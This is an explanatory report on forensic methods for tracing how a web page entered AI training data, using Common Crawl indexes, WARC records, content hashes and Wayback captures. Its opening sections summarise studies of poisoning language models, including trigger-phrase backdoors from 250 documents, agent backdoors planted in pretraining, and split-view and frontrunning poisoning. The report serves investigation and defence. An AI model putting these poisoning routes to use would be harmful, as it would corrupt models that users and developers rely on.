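# Crawl logs and snapshot hashes as evidence of how content entered AI training data

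## What has to be shown, and how web pages become training data

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, most of which comes from the public web. Sometimes a model misbehaves in a way that suggests it learned from a particular page. For example, it may repeat an odd error or do something harmful when a certain phrase appears. An investigator who suspects a page must show that it contained the content at the right time, that a crawler copied it, and that the copy reached the model's training data. The evidence consists mostly of crawl logs (records of what a crawler fetched and when), archived copies of pages, hashes that identify exact files, and documentation published by dataset builders. In this report, *suspect content* means the text, code or image under suspicion, whether or not anyone planted it.

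### Why a few documents matter

Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in training data. Earlier research on poisoning pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model, that percentage is an enormous amount of text, so under this assumption a handful of pages would hardly be worth tracing.

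In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

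Gibberish is a mild harm, and the experiment did not cover post-training, the later tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) went further on both counts in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The team, from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Anthropic and other institutions, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them on clean data to act as agents that issue commands on a user's computer. With poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. A prompt counted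 as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries, so these rates overstate the risk of any single attempt. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare-string rate fell to 1.4%. Standard capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, because poisoned and clean models scored within a point of each other after pretraining.

Both experiments start with the documents already in the training data. Hu and colleagues state this as their one assumption, but an investigator has to prove it.

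### From page to model

A web page's path into training data begins with a crawler, a program that requests web addresses and follows the links it finds. Some AI developers run their own crawlers. Many also rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and publishes the results in regular releases. At least 64% of 47 language models that appeared between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on its data, according to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*.

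Common Crawl stores each server response in a WARC file, the standard web archive format, along with the address, the date and hashes. A *capture* is one stored copy of what an address returned at one moment. The URL index is a lookup table that lists the file and position of every capture. A *snapshot* is a published collection gathered over a limited period, such as one Common Crawl release or one Wikipedia dump.

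Raw captures make poor training material because they are full of menus, advertising and spam, and the same page appears many times. Dataset builders therefore run them through a *curation pipeline*, which extracts the text, filters it and removes duplicates. The resulting set of documents is the *corpus*. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports document counts for a whole pipeline. Its developers began with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, unsuitable length, repetition and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left about 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. After the developers removed repeated passages and selected documents by topic and quality, the mix for the main training stage held 3.15 billion web documents.

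At most about one archived document in eighty made it through, then, although a deleted duplicate leaves its text behind in whichever copy survived.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for reader comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of Common Crawl pages. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed filters taken from the Olmo 3 pipeline. The three rates multiply:

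0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is a small chance for any one page, but across all of Common Crawl it would affect a larger share of documents than the 0.067% that Wikipedia contributes to the Olmo 3 data. An average like this is useful for judging whether a route is plausible, but it cannot show whether a particular comment got through.

Some developers publish the finished corpus, but many commercial ones keep it private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies annually on what they disclose, reported an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

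In the last step, the training run draws documents from the corpus, some several times and some not at all. Training of the larger Olmo 3 model stopped after 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in its mix, so the model was not trained on roughly 7% of the mix at that stage.

### Lists of addresses, stored copies and content hashes

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the two forms of dataset distributed and centralized. More descriptive names are *URL-list dataset* and *snapshot dataset*.

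A URL-list dataset contains web addresses with labels or captions, and each user downloads the content separately. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses with captions. Maintainers publish only the list because the images would fill several hundred terabytes, and also for privacy and copyright reasons. A snapshot dataset includes the content, so every user receives the same bytes. Common Crawl and Wikipedia publish snapshots.

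The maintainer of a URL-list dataset sees the content at time *t*, and a user downloads it at a later time *t′*. The list doesn't guarantee that an address still returns the same content. Whoever controls the address can swap the content (split-view poisoning), and two developers who worked from the same list may have trained on different images. A snapshot dataset avoids this problem, but it preserves whatever the page held at the moment of collection. If a malicious edit to an encyclopedia article lasts ten minutes and the snapshot is taken during that time, the edit stays in the snapshot after moderators have reverted it. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will be taken can time an edit so that the snapshot captures it (frontrunning poisoning).

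A *content hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the exact bytes of a file. Users can compare hashes to check whether two copies are the same. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, and capitalizing the h changes that to 185f8db32271fe25. The full hashes are 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

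If the maintainer of an image list publishes the hash of each image as it was at time *t*, a user can hash the file they download at *t′* and compare the two. A match means that the bytes are identical, for all practical purposes. A mismatch means only that something changed, and the change may be innocent. Carlini and colleagues point out that resizing, cropping or re-encoding an image is enough to change its hash. A hash contains no date, so evidence of when it was computed has to come from elsewhere.

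### Five facts and their records

The claim that a page corrupted a model combines several claims, and a different kind of record is relevant to each. In the table below, a *manifest* is a list of every item in a dataset version, with each item's hash and source.

| Fact | Records that bear on it | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The site served the content | Server logs, the site's version history, independent archive copies | That any crawler received it |
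| A crawler captured it | The URL index and the WARC file with the response | That a dataset builder kept the capture |
| A dataset version contains it | The dataset itself, or its manifest | That the developer used this version and kept the item |
| The developer's corpus kept it | The developer's manifests and pipeline logs, or the corpus if it is public | That the training run drew the document |
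| This model trained on it | The training run's record of the documents it read | That the content caused the behaviour |

A page that a site serves may never be crawled, and a crawled page may never enter a training corpus. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that website owners deploy against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps a crawler in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. Reddit users had disclosed eight public addresses that served such output, and Common Crawl held output from three of them. It had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze during 2025, within the period covered by FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. Two of the crawls involved held 36 of those captures. The researchers searched the FineWeb text from those two crawls and found one maze page. Its timestamp matched the capture to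 the second, so the archived page and the FineWeb document came from the same fetch.

This is about as strong as evidence of a page's presence in a dataset gets. It does not show which developers kept the page after downloading FineWeb, or whether any model learned from it. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material.

It is easier to infer backward from the dataset to the crawl. A FineWeb document with a matching capture must have come from a crawl, and the crawler must have received it from a server. A human visitor may not have seen the same content. Operators who use Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately faulty text and code, set up their servers to send its output to requests that look like they come from crawlers. Someone who opens the same address in a browser may see an ordinary page, so a screenshot is weak evidence of what a crawler received.

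When the developer's records are closed, outsiders often try to establish the last fact in the table by testing the model. A membership inference test looks for signs that a model was trained on a text, such as predicting it unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that such a test is statistically unsound as proof. Proof requires a low false positive rate, and measuring that rate requires models known not to have been trained on the text. Outsiders do not know what the training set contained and cannot feasibly retrain a large model without the text. Zhang and colleagues accept three other methods: inserting special test strings into the data (canaries), watermarking the data, and getting the model to reproduce the text. Canaries and watermarks must be added before the text is crawled, so an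 investigator who starts from a misbehaving model can usually only try to get it to reproduce the text.

### Reading the dates

Dates are most reliable for ruling things out. The Common Crawl text used to train Olmo 3 stops at 31 December 2024, so content that first appeared on the web in March 2025 cannot have entered the model that way.

Crawl logs and snapshot hashes can also help separate planted content from ordinary bad data, though less firmly. An error that sat on a page for years before anyone trained a language model looks like an accident. A passage that appeared minutes before a Wikipedia snapshot and vanished soon afterwards looks more like an attempt to get into the snapshot. Either reading can be wrong, because some ordinary vandalism will be captured by chance, and an old web address may have a new owner and new content.

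*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" to an innocent error in the scanning of two papers from the 1950s, which joined words from neighbouring columns. The term reappeared in papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. To find out when it entered AI models, the researchers gave several models the opening of the original passages. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense term, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. From this pattern and public information about the models' training data, the researchers judged Common Crawl to be the "most likely" route, but OpenAI has not released the data needed to settle the question.

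The date on a document in a corpus can also mislead. From each group of near-identical documents it finds, the *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date. A text from 2015 may therefore have a 2024 date in the corpus, and an investigator who relied on that date alone would mistake an old error for a recent one.

Dates alone do not establish motive. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda online. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) documents Pravda content in Common Crawl and says the network is almost certainly an attempt to shape language models' answers. That judgement is about the whole operation, and the capture date of one page could not support it.

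Dates also don't establish that a page affected the model. The suspect page may be one of thousands with the same message, none of them planted. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave, and reports that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment (behaviour at odds with what developers intend). If such discussion in general caused the behaviour under investigation, it is a mistake to look for a single responsible page.

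The direct way to show that content affected a model is to train the same model without it and compare the two. Hu and colleagues could do this because their models were small, and the models trained without the content never issued the attacker's command on any prompt. The comparison is expensive for larger models. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at market prices, and the leading commercial models are far larger.

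## Finding the page in Common Crawl and dating the change

An investigator who has the URL of a suspect page can look it up in Common Crawl, because the whole archive is free to download. The archive holds more than 10 petabytes collected since 2008, and Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. The October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, which Common Crawl puts at 371 TiB (about 408 terabytes) uncompressed.

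An investigator needs the date of the individual capture because the crawler may have fetched two pages in the same release almost two weeks apart. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled pages from all 71 crawls published between January 2019 and August 2026. They reported a median duration of 13.1 days and an average of 2.74 billion captures per crawl.

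### What a crawl contains

Each crawl comes in three main sets of files. WARC files hold the server responses, WAT files hold metadata such as response headers and the links on each page, and WET files hold only the plain text that Common Crawl extracted from each page. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 100,000 files of each kind, with compressed sizes of 84.78 TiB for WARC, 13.92 TiB for WAT and 5.84 TiB for WET.

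A Common Crawl tutorial follows one page through all three. The page is the Aragonese Wikipedia article about Escopete, a Spanish village, and the crawler fetched it on 18 May 2024 at 01:58:10 UTC. The tutorial's small WARC file has four records: a description of the file, the crawler's request, the server's response, and metadata about the response. The response matters most because it contains the page. The request contains the headers the crawler sent, which can be useful if the site may have treated crawlers differently from human visitors.

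A Common Crawl WARC file is about a gigabyte and holds around 30,000 pages. The URL index makes it possible to find a page without searching the whole file, and it comes in two forms. The CDXJ index is a sorted text file with one line per capture, and it suits lookups of single pages. The columnar index holds much the same information as a database table, which suits bulk searches, such as listing every capture from a domain. Common Crawl renamed the columnar index the "URL Index" in June 2026 (*The Columnar Index Is Now the URL Index*, 2026), so its recent documentation uses that name only for the columnar form.

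### Looking up the page

The first step is to choose which crawls to search. Each crawl has its own index, and Common Crawl lists the start and end dates of every crawl in a file called collinfo.json. It helps to start well before the suspect content could have appeared, because dating a change requires at least one copy from before it.

The next step is to query the address. A plain query returns captures of one exact address, while a wildcard query returns captures of everything under a path or domain, with up to 15,000 results on the first page by default. A wildcard query is often necessary because the crawler stores a page under whatever address it followed. Search Engine Journal describes a site owner who looked up one of their own articles and found it in only one of the last 12 crawls. The crawler had followed a newsletter link, so the copy was stored under an address with tracking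 codes, and a query for the clean address alone would have missed it.

For the Escopete article, the index line contains these main fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Key | org,wikipedia,an)/wiki/escopete | The address, rearranged for sorting |
| Timestamp | 20240518015810 | The time of capture: year, month, day, hour, minute, second |
| Status | 200 | The server returned the page normally |
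| Digest | RY7PLBUFQNI2FFV5FTUQK72W6SNPXLQU | A hash of the response body |
| File name | CC-MAIN-20240517233122-20240518023122-00000.warc.gz | The WARC file that holds the capture (folder path left out) |
| Offset | 80610731 | The number of bytes in the file before the record begins |
| Length | 17423 | The size of the compressed record in bytes |

The index key drops "www." and puts everything in lower case, so different addresses can share a key. The index line also gives the full address, which the investigator should check.

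A status other than 200 usually means the capture does not contain the page. The code 404 means the server found nothing at the address, and codes such as 301 and 302 mean it redirected the crawler to another address. Common Crawl's index has included redirect targets since November 2019, so the investigator can look up the new address too.

The digest in the index is the *payload digest*, a hash of the response body. Common Crawl computes it with SHA-1, which is older than SHA-256. Two captures with the same payload digest have the same body, assuming nobody has tampered with the records.

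The file name, offset and length are enough to retrieve the capture without downloading the rest of the file. The investigator asks the data server for a range of bytes that begins at the offset. The last byte is:

80,610,731 + 17,423 − 1 = 80,628,153

The reply is about 17 kilobytes instead of a gigabyte. This works because Common Crawl compresses every record separately, so software can unpack one without reading those before it. Free tools such as cdx_toolkit can query the indexes and fetch the record in a single command. In May 2026, Common Crawl (2026) opened its index and data to programs that run in a web browser. Common Crawl strictly limits how fast anyone can query the index server and directs heavier users to the columnar index.

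A columnar search covers more data but is still manageable. The tutorial's example search takes about a minute to find the Escopete capture among 2.7 billion records, using a computer with many processor cores and a fast connection. Common Crawl's guide to the columnar index, *URL Index*, gives a maximum cost of about $1.50, as of September 2025, for searching one crawl through Amazon's paid query service.

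### Reading the record

The unpacked record begins with headers written by the crawler, followed by the server's own headers and then the page. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, the guide to the CDXJ form, prints the headers for a capture of the organization's "Get Started" page from October 2025. The ones that matter most to an investigator are:

- WARC-Date, the time of capture: 16 October 2025 at 19:21:09 UTC.
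- WARC-Target-URI, the exact address that the crawler requested.
- WARC-IP-Address, the numerical address of the server that answered. It can help to show whether a site had moved to a different host.
- WARC-Payload-Digest, the hash of the body, which should match the digest in the index.
- WARC-Block-Digest, a second hash that covers the server's headers as well as the body.

If the address, time or payload digest differs from the index line, the investigator has probably fetched the wrong record. The server's headers below these also include a date. In this capture it matches WARC-Date to the second, which is useful because the two times normally come from different clocks. A difference would not prove that anything was wrong, since a server may return a stored copy with an older date.

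The page's HTML comes after the headers. Anyone can search it for the suspect content in a text editor. This is better than opening the file in a browser, which may run scripts that fetch newer material from the live site. Common Crawl has released warc2zip, which converts WARC archives into zip files, for people who prefer ordinary software to command-line tools.

### What each date means

A crawl's label is a poor guide to when a page was captured. The Escopete capture belongs to CC-MAIN-2024-22, but the 22nd week of 2024 began on 27 May, nine days after the crawler fetched the page. The August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August, but its label, CC-MAIN-2026-34, refers to the week beginning 17 August. *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl that ran from 10 to 23 April but has the label for the week beginning 20 April.

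Older labels can be wrong in the other direction, giving a week before the crawl started. Skeptric's blog post *Common Crawl Time Ranges*, which estimates each crawl's span from its captures of English Wikipedia, puts the earliest capture in CC-MAIN-2014-23 at 9 July 2014, about a month after week 23, which fell in early June. The post also estimates that the crawl labelled 2009-2010 lasted 435 days.

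The dates in WARC file names also may not show when a page was captured, so the timestamp in the index, or WARC-Date in the record, is the one to use. The name of the file that holds the Escopete capture contains two times, 23:31:22 on 17 May and 02:31:22 on 18 May, and the capture falls between them. File names from earlier years did not work this way. Skeptric lists a Wikipedia capture made on 31 January 2015, but the name of its file contains a time on 24 January.

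Even an exact capture date shows only that the content appeared on the page by then. The page may have been online for years before the crawler found it. About a third of the pages in the August 2026 crawl, 0.7 billion out of 2.14 billion, had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, and there is no reason to think they were all new to the web.

A date printed on the page may be closer to the truth, but the site owner can set it to anything. A minority of responses also include a Last-Modified header, which is supposed to give the time of the page's latest change, but some servers insert the current time whenever they build a page. An investigator can use these dates as leads and test them against captures. If a page dated 2019 lacks the suspect content in a 2025 capture but has it in a 2026 capture, the page has changed since its stated date.

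The release date matters for questions about training. Common Crawl published the August 2026 crawl on 24 August, four days after crawling ended, so a dataset builder who relied on its public releases could not have obtained those captures before that date.

### Records of unchanged pages

When a crawler returns to a page, it can ask the server to send the page only if it has changed. If the server has no newer version, it replies with status 304, "not modified", and sends no body. Common Crawl stores this reply as a *revisit record*, which shows that the crawler checked the page but doesn't contain another copy of it. This practice began with the August 2018 crawl, and earlier crawls kept no revisit records (Vaughan, 2024, *July 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

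Revisit records are easy to miss or misread. Common Crawl stores them with redirects and missing pages in a part of each crawl called "crawldiagnostics", so a search of successful captures does not find them. Greenstone's *WARC, WET, WAT FILES*, a set of technical notes, quotes Common Crawl's original announcement that each revisit record would have the hash of an empty body as its digest, because the columnar index required a value in that field. An investigator who compared only digests might think that someone had emptied the page and then restored it. Common Crawl later removed the digest field for these records from its indexes.

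A revisit record is weaker evidence than a full capture because it depends on the server having answered correctly and includes no stored page to read. It can still show that a page probably had not changed by a certain date.

The crawler's schedule also makes a change harder to date. The crawler waits longer before its next visit whenever it finds a page unchanged, according to *Question about the process of crawling*, a mailing-list exchange between a user and a Common Crawl engineer (soyeon and Nagel, 2023). Common Crawl (2026) confirms that it fetches such pages less and less often. This leaves wide gaps in the history of pages that rarely change. If someone buys an abandoned site and alters a page that had stayed the same for years, the last clean copy may be quite old.

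### Bracketing the change

To date a change, the investigator looks for two consecutive captures, the last without the suspect content and the first with it. The content must have appeared between them, so how narrowly the change can be dated depends on when the crawler visited. The July 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 25 July and the August crawl from 7 to 20 August. If each crawl fetched a page once, the two captures are between 13 and 44 days apart.

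The first change of digest may not mark the edit being dated, because a new advert, the current date in a page footer or a hidden security code is enough to change the digest. For example, the crawler fetched Common Crawl's "Get Started" page on 14 October 2025 at an address with "www." and on 16 October at the same address without it, and the two digests are completely different. The compressed records differ in length by only 20 bytes, which suggests a small change, but identifying it requires comparing the stored pages.

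In this invented example, a model tells users to turn off their firewall before resetting a router, and investigators find the same advice on a small help site. Common Crawl has five captures of the page and one revisit record. The digests are shortened to eight characters.

| Date and time (UTC) | Record | Digest | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2026, 04:10 | Capture 1 | 4KZ6QWTA | Normal instructions |
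| 12 February 2026, 22:41 | Capture 2 | 4KZ6QWTA | Normal instructions |
| 15 April 2026, 08:05 | Capture 3 | HT2MB7XE | Normal instructions, with a new advert |
| 14 May 2026, 02:16 | Revisit record | None | No text stored; server reported no change |
| 18 July 2026, 13:27 | Capture 4 | VJ5RNC3D | Firewall advice present |
| 11 August 2026, 19:52 | Capture 5 | P6YLO2GU | Firewall advice present, with a new date in the footer |

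The first two digests match, so there is no need to compare those pages. The digest then changes three times, but only one change matters. An investigator who relied on the first would conclude that the advice appeared between 12 February and 15 April, which is wrong. The text shows that the April copy is the last clean one and the July copy the first suspect one:

15 April 2026, 08:05 < time of insertion ≤ 18 July 2026, 13:27

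That is an interval of about 94 days. If the server's response on 14 May was correct, the page still had its April content then, and the interval shrinks to about 65 days. It makes sense to report both figures, because the shorter one holds only if that response was correct.

The calculation dates the insertion that led to capture 4, but it does not rule out an earlier one. Someone could have added the advice in March and removed it before 15 April without any of these records showing it. Several clean captures in a row make this less likely, but a brief edit could still fall between them.

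### Comparing the texts

To compare two captures, the investigator extracts the text from each WARC record and runs a program that lists the lines added and removed. Both extractions should use the same software and settings, because different extractors keep different parts of a page. Visokay and colleagues used trafilatura, a free tool designed to isolate the main text and discard menus. Common Crawl's WET files also contain extracted text, but they have no published index, so extracting the text from the WARC record is usually easier. It may also be more accurate for old pages. According to Common Crawl's *Errata*, a list of known faults in its data, WET files made before November 2016 could garble pages that did not use the common UTF-8 character encoding.

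Comparing the HTML also helps, because suspect content may sit in a comment, an image description or a block that the page hides from visitors, any of which a text extractor may discard. If the HTML contains the content and the extracted text doesn't, the crawler captured it, but a dataset builder's extractor might have removed it.

Before calling a capture clean, the investigator should also check that it is complete. Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut off responses at 1 MiB, so a passage beyond that point would be missing from the copy even if the site had served it. The limit is now 5 MiB.

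Digests are unreliable signs of meaningful change, but they are good for finding exact copies. The columnar index includes them, so searching for a suspect page's digest can find other addresses that returned the same bytes. In the invented example, a search for the full VJ5RNC3D digest might find a mirror of the help site with an earlier capture date. It would miss copies with a different advert, which investigators would have to search for by their text.

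### Adding captures from the Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages, can often narrow the interval. Archivarix's post *Common Crawl as an Alternative Data Source for Website Restoration* reports that the Wayback Machine's holdings go back to 1996 and give a more continuous history of changes than Common Crawl's monthly crawls. Its coverage of any particular page still varies, so the practical approach is to query both archives, which use the same index format, and combine the captures in one list sorted by time.

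Suppose the Wayback Machine has two copies of the invented help page, a clean one captured on 2 June and one captured on 29 June that contains the firewall advice. The interval in which the page could have changed then falls from 94 days to 27, and it no longer depends on the revisit record. The investigator should again compare the stored page content. It is better to download the original version of each copy, because the Wayback Machine normally adds a toolbar and changes links when it displays a page.

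Combining the archives assumes that both crawlers received the same page, but a site may vary its content by visitor. If a clean Wayback copy and a suspect Common Crawl copy date from the same hour, the page may have changed in between, or the site may have been serving two versions. If further captures are always clean in one archive and always suspect in the other, the site was more likely serving two versions.

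The Wayback copies help to date the edit, but they don't show what Common Crawl collected. In the example, the site was already serving the firewall advice on 29 June, but the first Common Crawl capture with it dates from 18 July. A corpus built only from Common Crawl releases up to June 2026 therefore could not have taken the advice from the captures listed here. The advice could have come from another address or from a developer's own crawler, and those possibilities need a separate search.

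## When Common Crawl has no copy: the possible reasons, and what server logs can add

A search for a suspect page in Common Crawl will often find nothing. This is weak evidence that the page stayed out of the training data, because an AI developer may have fetched it with its own crawler. Common Crawl may also have a copy that the search missed, since its search tools can omit pages that are in the files. Otherwise, its crawler may have skipped the page that month or stored it without the suspect content.

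### Each crawl is a sample

Nobody knows what share of the web a crawl covers, because there is no complete list of pages to compare it with. Such a list is impossible, since some sites generate new pages for as long as a crawler keeps requesting them. In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine, a tool that traps crawlers this way. Each request turned up 4.37 new addresses on average, and 5,053 addresses had not yet been visited when the crawl reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests. On a control site of ordinary pages, the crawler ran out of addresses after 395 requests.

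Common Crawl therefore has to choose what to fetch. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) explains that it limits how much it fetches from each host (a named web server; a large site may have several) and ranks sites by how central they are in the network of links. *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan, 2025) reports 2.74 billion pages from 46.7 million hosts, an average of about 59 pages per host. Common Crawl's figures for February 2026 are 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts, or about 46 per host. A page deep inside a large site can thus drop out of the archive even if nothing on the site has changed.

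New addresses, which made up about a third of the August 2026 crawl, also compete with old ones for space.

Two studies from 2026 estimate how much a repeated crawl misses. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) examines 15 crawls of German university websites, made between 2013 and 2021 for an archive separate from Common Crawl. Each crawl started from about 150 university sites and stopped at roughly 100 million records.

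Their method resembles the way ecologists count animals, by tagging one sample and seeing how many tagged animals turn up in the next. Two crawls of the same sites overlap only partly, both because each crawl misses pages and because pages disappear in between. Comparing crawls made at different intervals makes it possible to separate the two effects. If *c* is the share of available addresses that a crawl captures, and *α* is the share of addresses that survive a year, then the share of one crawl's addresses that reappear in another crawl *t* years later should be:

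c × αᵗ

The best fit was *c* = 0.46 and *α* = 0.73. Each crawl captured about 46% of the addresses it could have reached, and about 27% of addresses disappeared each year. For two crawls a year apart, the numbers work out as follows:

- Captured again: 0.73 × 0.46 ≈ 34%
- Still available but missed: 0.73 × 0.54 ≈ 39%
- Gone: 27%

By this estimate, about six in ten of the addresses missing from the second crawl were still available, so an investigator who assumed that a missing page had gone offline would be wrong more often than not.

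The model simplifies by treating each crawl as a random draw, which gives three crawls in a row about a 16% chance (0.54³) of all missing a page that stayed online. The real chance is probably higher for some pages, because the reason the crawler skipped them once, such as a low rank or a block, may still apply next time. The study also counted addresses rather than content, so a page counted as surviving may have changed completely.

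The second study, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, examines Common Crawl itself, but only at the level of domains. In 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, Paris and colleagues found that about 40% of domains behaved like a permanent core included in every crawl, while the rest appeared in some crawls and not others. They estimated that the crawl covered about 78% of domains, although their two estimation methods did not fully agree.

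These figures do not hold for individual pages. When the same team applied the model to addresses on the German university sites, the permanent core fell to about 6%. A domain may appear in every crawl while most of its pages appear only occasionally.

### Faults in the archive

Some gaps come from mistakes or technical limits at Common Crawl. Its *Errata* page gives the crawls that each known fault affects, and it is worth checking before drawing any conclusion from an empty result. Common Crawl's list and release notes include these:

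| Fault or limit | Crawls affected | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Long responses cut off | At 1 MiB before March 2025, at 5 MiB since | A passage near the end of a long page is missing |
| Some two-level country domains excluded | CC-MAIN-2022-40 to CC-MAIN-2023-40 | Whole sites are missing |
| Status codes missing from the indexes | CC-MAIN-2015-06 to CC-MAIN-2015-11 | A search limited to successful captures finds nothing |
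| Fetch times for robots.txt files may be wrong | Some crawls from CC-MAIN-2016-36 to CC-MAIN-2019-47 | A site seems to have started blocking the crawler earlier or later than it did |
| No language labels | All crawls before CC-MAIN-2018-39 | A search limited to one language finds nothing |
| Older ARC file format | Crawls up to 2012 | Software that reads only WARC files fails |

The size limit used to truncate many more pages than it does now. Vaughan compares the February and March 2025 crawls, which were almost equal in size. When the limit rose, the share of truncated documents fell from 2.25% to 0.14%. In a crawl of about 2.7 billion documents, that is a drop from roughly 60 million to about 4 million. For ordinary HTML pages, the share fell from 2.2% to 0.04%.

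Before March 2025, 25.7% of the PDFs in Common Crawl were truncated; the share has since fallen to 6.8%. A truncated PDF may not open properly, because the table that locates its contents is normally at the end of the file. If the document in question was a long PDF, an older capture may exist but be unusable.

The country-domain fault lasted from 22 September 2022, when a bad setting entered Common Crawl's exclusion list, until 27 October 2023. It affected two-level country domains, which are endings such as ".co.uk" under which many unrelated sites register their names. An investigator can check whether the fault could explain a gap by searching the same crawls for other sites with the same ending. If there are none, but there are plenty in earlier and later crawls, the setting is probably why the page is missing.

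The robots.txt fault matters because a site can use that file to tell crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl obeys it. Each release includes the robots.txt files the crawler fetched, so an investigator can check whether a missing page was off limits at the time. For crawls from the affected years, the stored rules are still useful, but the exact fetch times recorded for them may be unreliable.

Many sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that in 2025 CCBot became the crawler most widely blocked by the top 1,000 websites. A block explains why later copies are missing, but it does not remove copies Common Crawl had already collected.

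### Pages stored without the suspect content

CCBot does not run the scripts on a page. Many modern sites send a nearly empty page with a script that fetches and displays the text. A visitor sees an article, but Common Crawl stores only the nearly empty page. The index still lists the capture with status 200 (success), so it looks like a complete copy.

Not running scripts can also lead CCBot to capture more text than a reader sees. According to PPC Land, many news sites briefly send the full article and then use a script to check whether the reader subscribes. CCBot never runs that script, so the full article ends up in the archive. A reader stopped by a paywall might wrongly assume that the crawler was stopped too.

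Whether a crawler captures a piece of content depends more on how the site delivers it than on whether visitors can see it. Graf and colleagues found that reader comments are generally part of the HTML that a server sends, so they reach the archive. The main content of automated advertising never appears in the scraped text. To see roughly what the crawler would have received, an investigator can turn off scripts in the browser or read the page's source. If a script loads the suspect text from a separate data file, that file's address is worth looking up too.

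Some content, such as the faulty text and code that the service Poison Fountain generates for crawlers, is different for every request. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses and found that every error they had confirmed by hand appeared exactly once. A search for the exact wording of one response would therefore fail even if Common Crawl had stored dozens of others from the same address.

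The same researchers give an unusually clear account of why known sources can be missing. Of the eight addresses disclosed on Reddit, five had no tool output in Common Crawl, each for a different reason:

- One site blocked AI crawlers.
- One used scripts to draw its content in the browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without it.
- One answered only with messages that the crawler was making too many requests.
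- One served ordinary blog pages.
- One, an independent installation of Poison Fountain, had no record in Common Crawl at all.

Only the last case has no record at all. An investigator who just searched for the domains could have counted the blog and the script-drawn site as evidence that tool output had been archived. The researchers avoided this by counting only pages whose content they had checked.

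Searching Common Crawl for every disclosed address can still miss most of the content. Zhang and colleagues also checked two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no Reddit post in their data had mentioned. Common Crawl held 4,353 distinct documents of tool output from these two sites, 88.5% of all the output they found.

### The "no captures" dispute

Common Crawl's search tool can report that a page is missing when the page is still in the files. Alex Reisner revealed this in *The Atlantic* in November 2025, after investigating what happened when publishers asked Common Crawl to delete their articles. According to PPC Land, a search for the *New York Times* domain returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. Reisner found the same false result in several crawls for more than 1,000 other domains, most of them belonging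 to publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *The Atlantic*.

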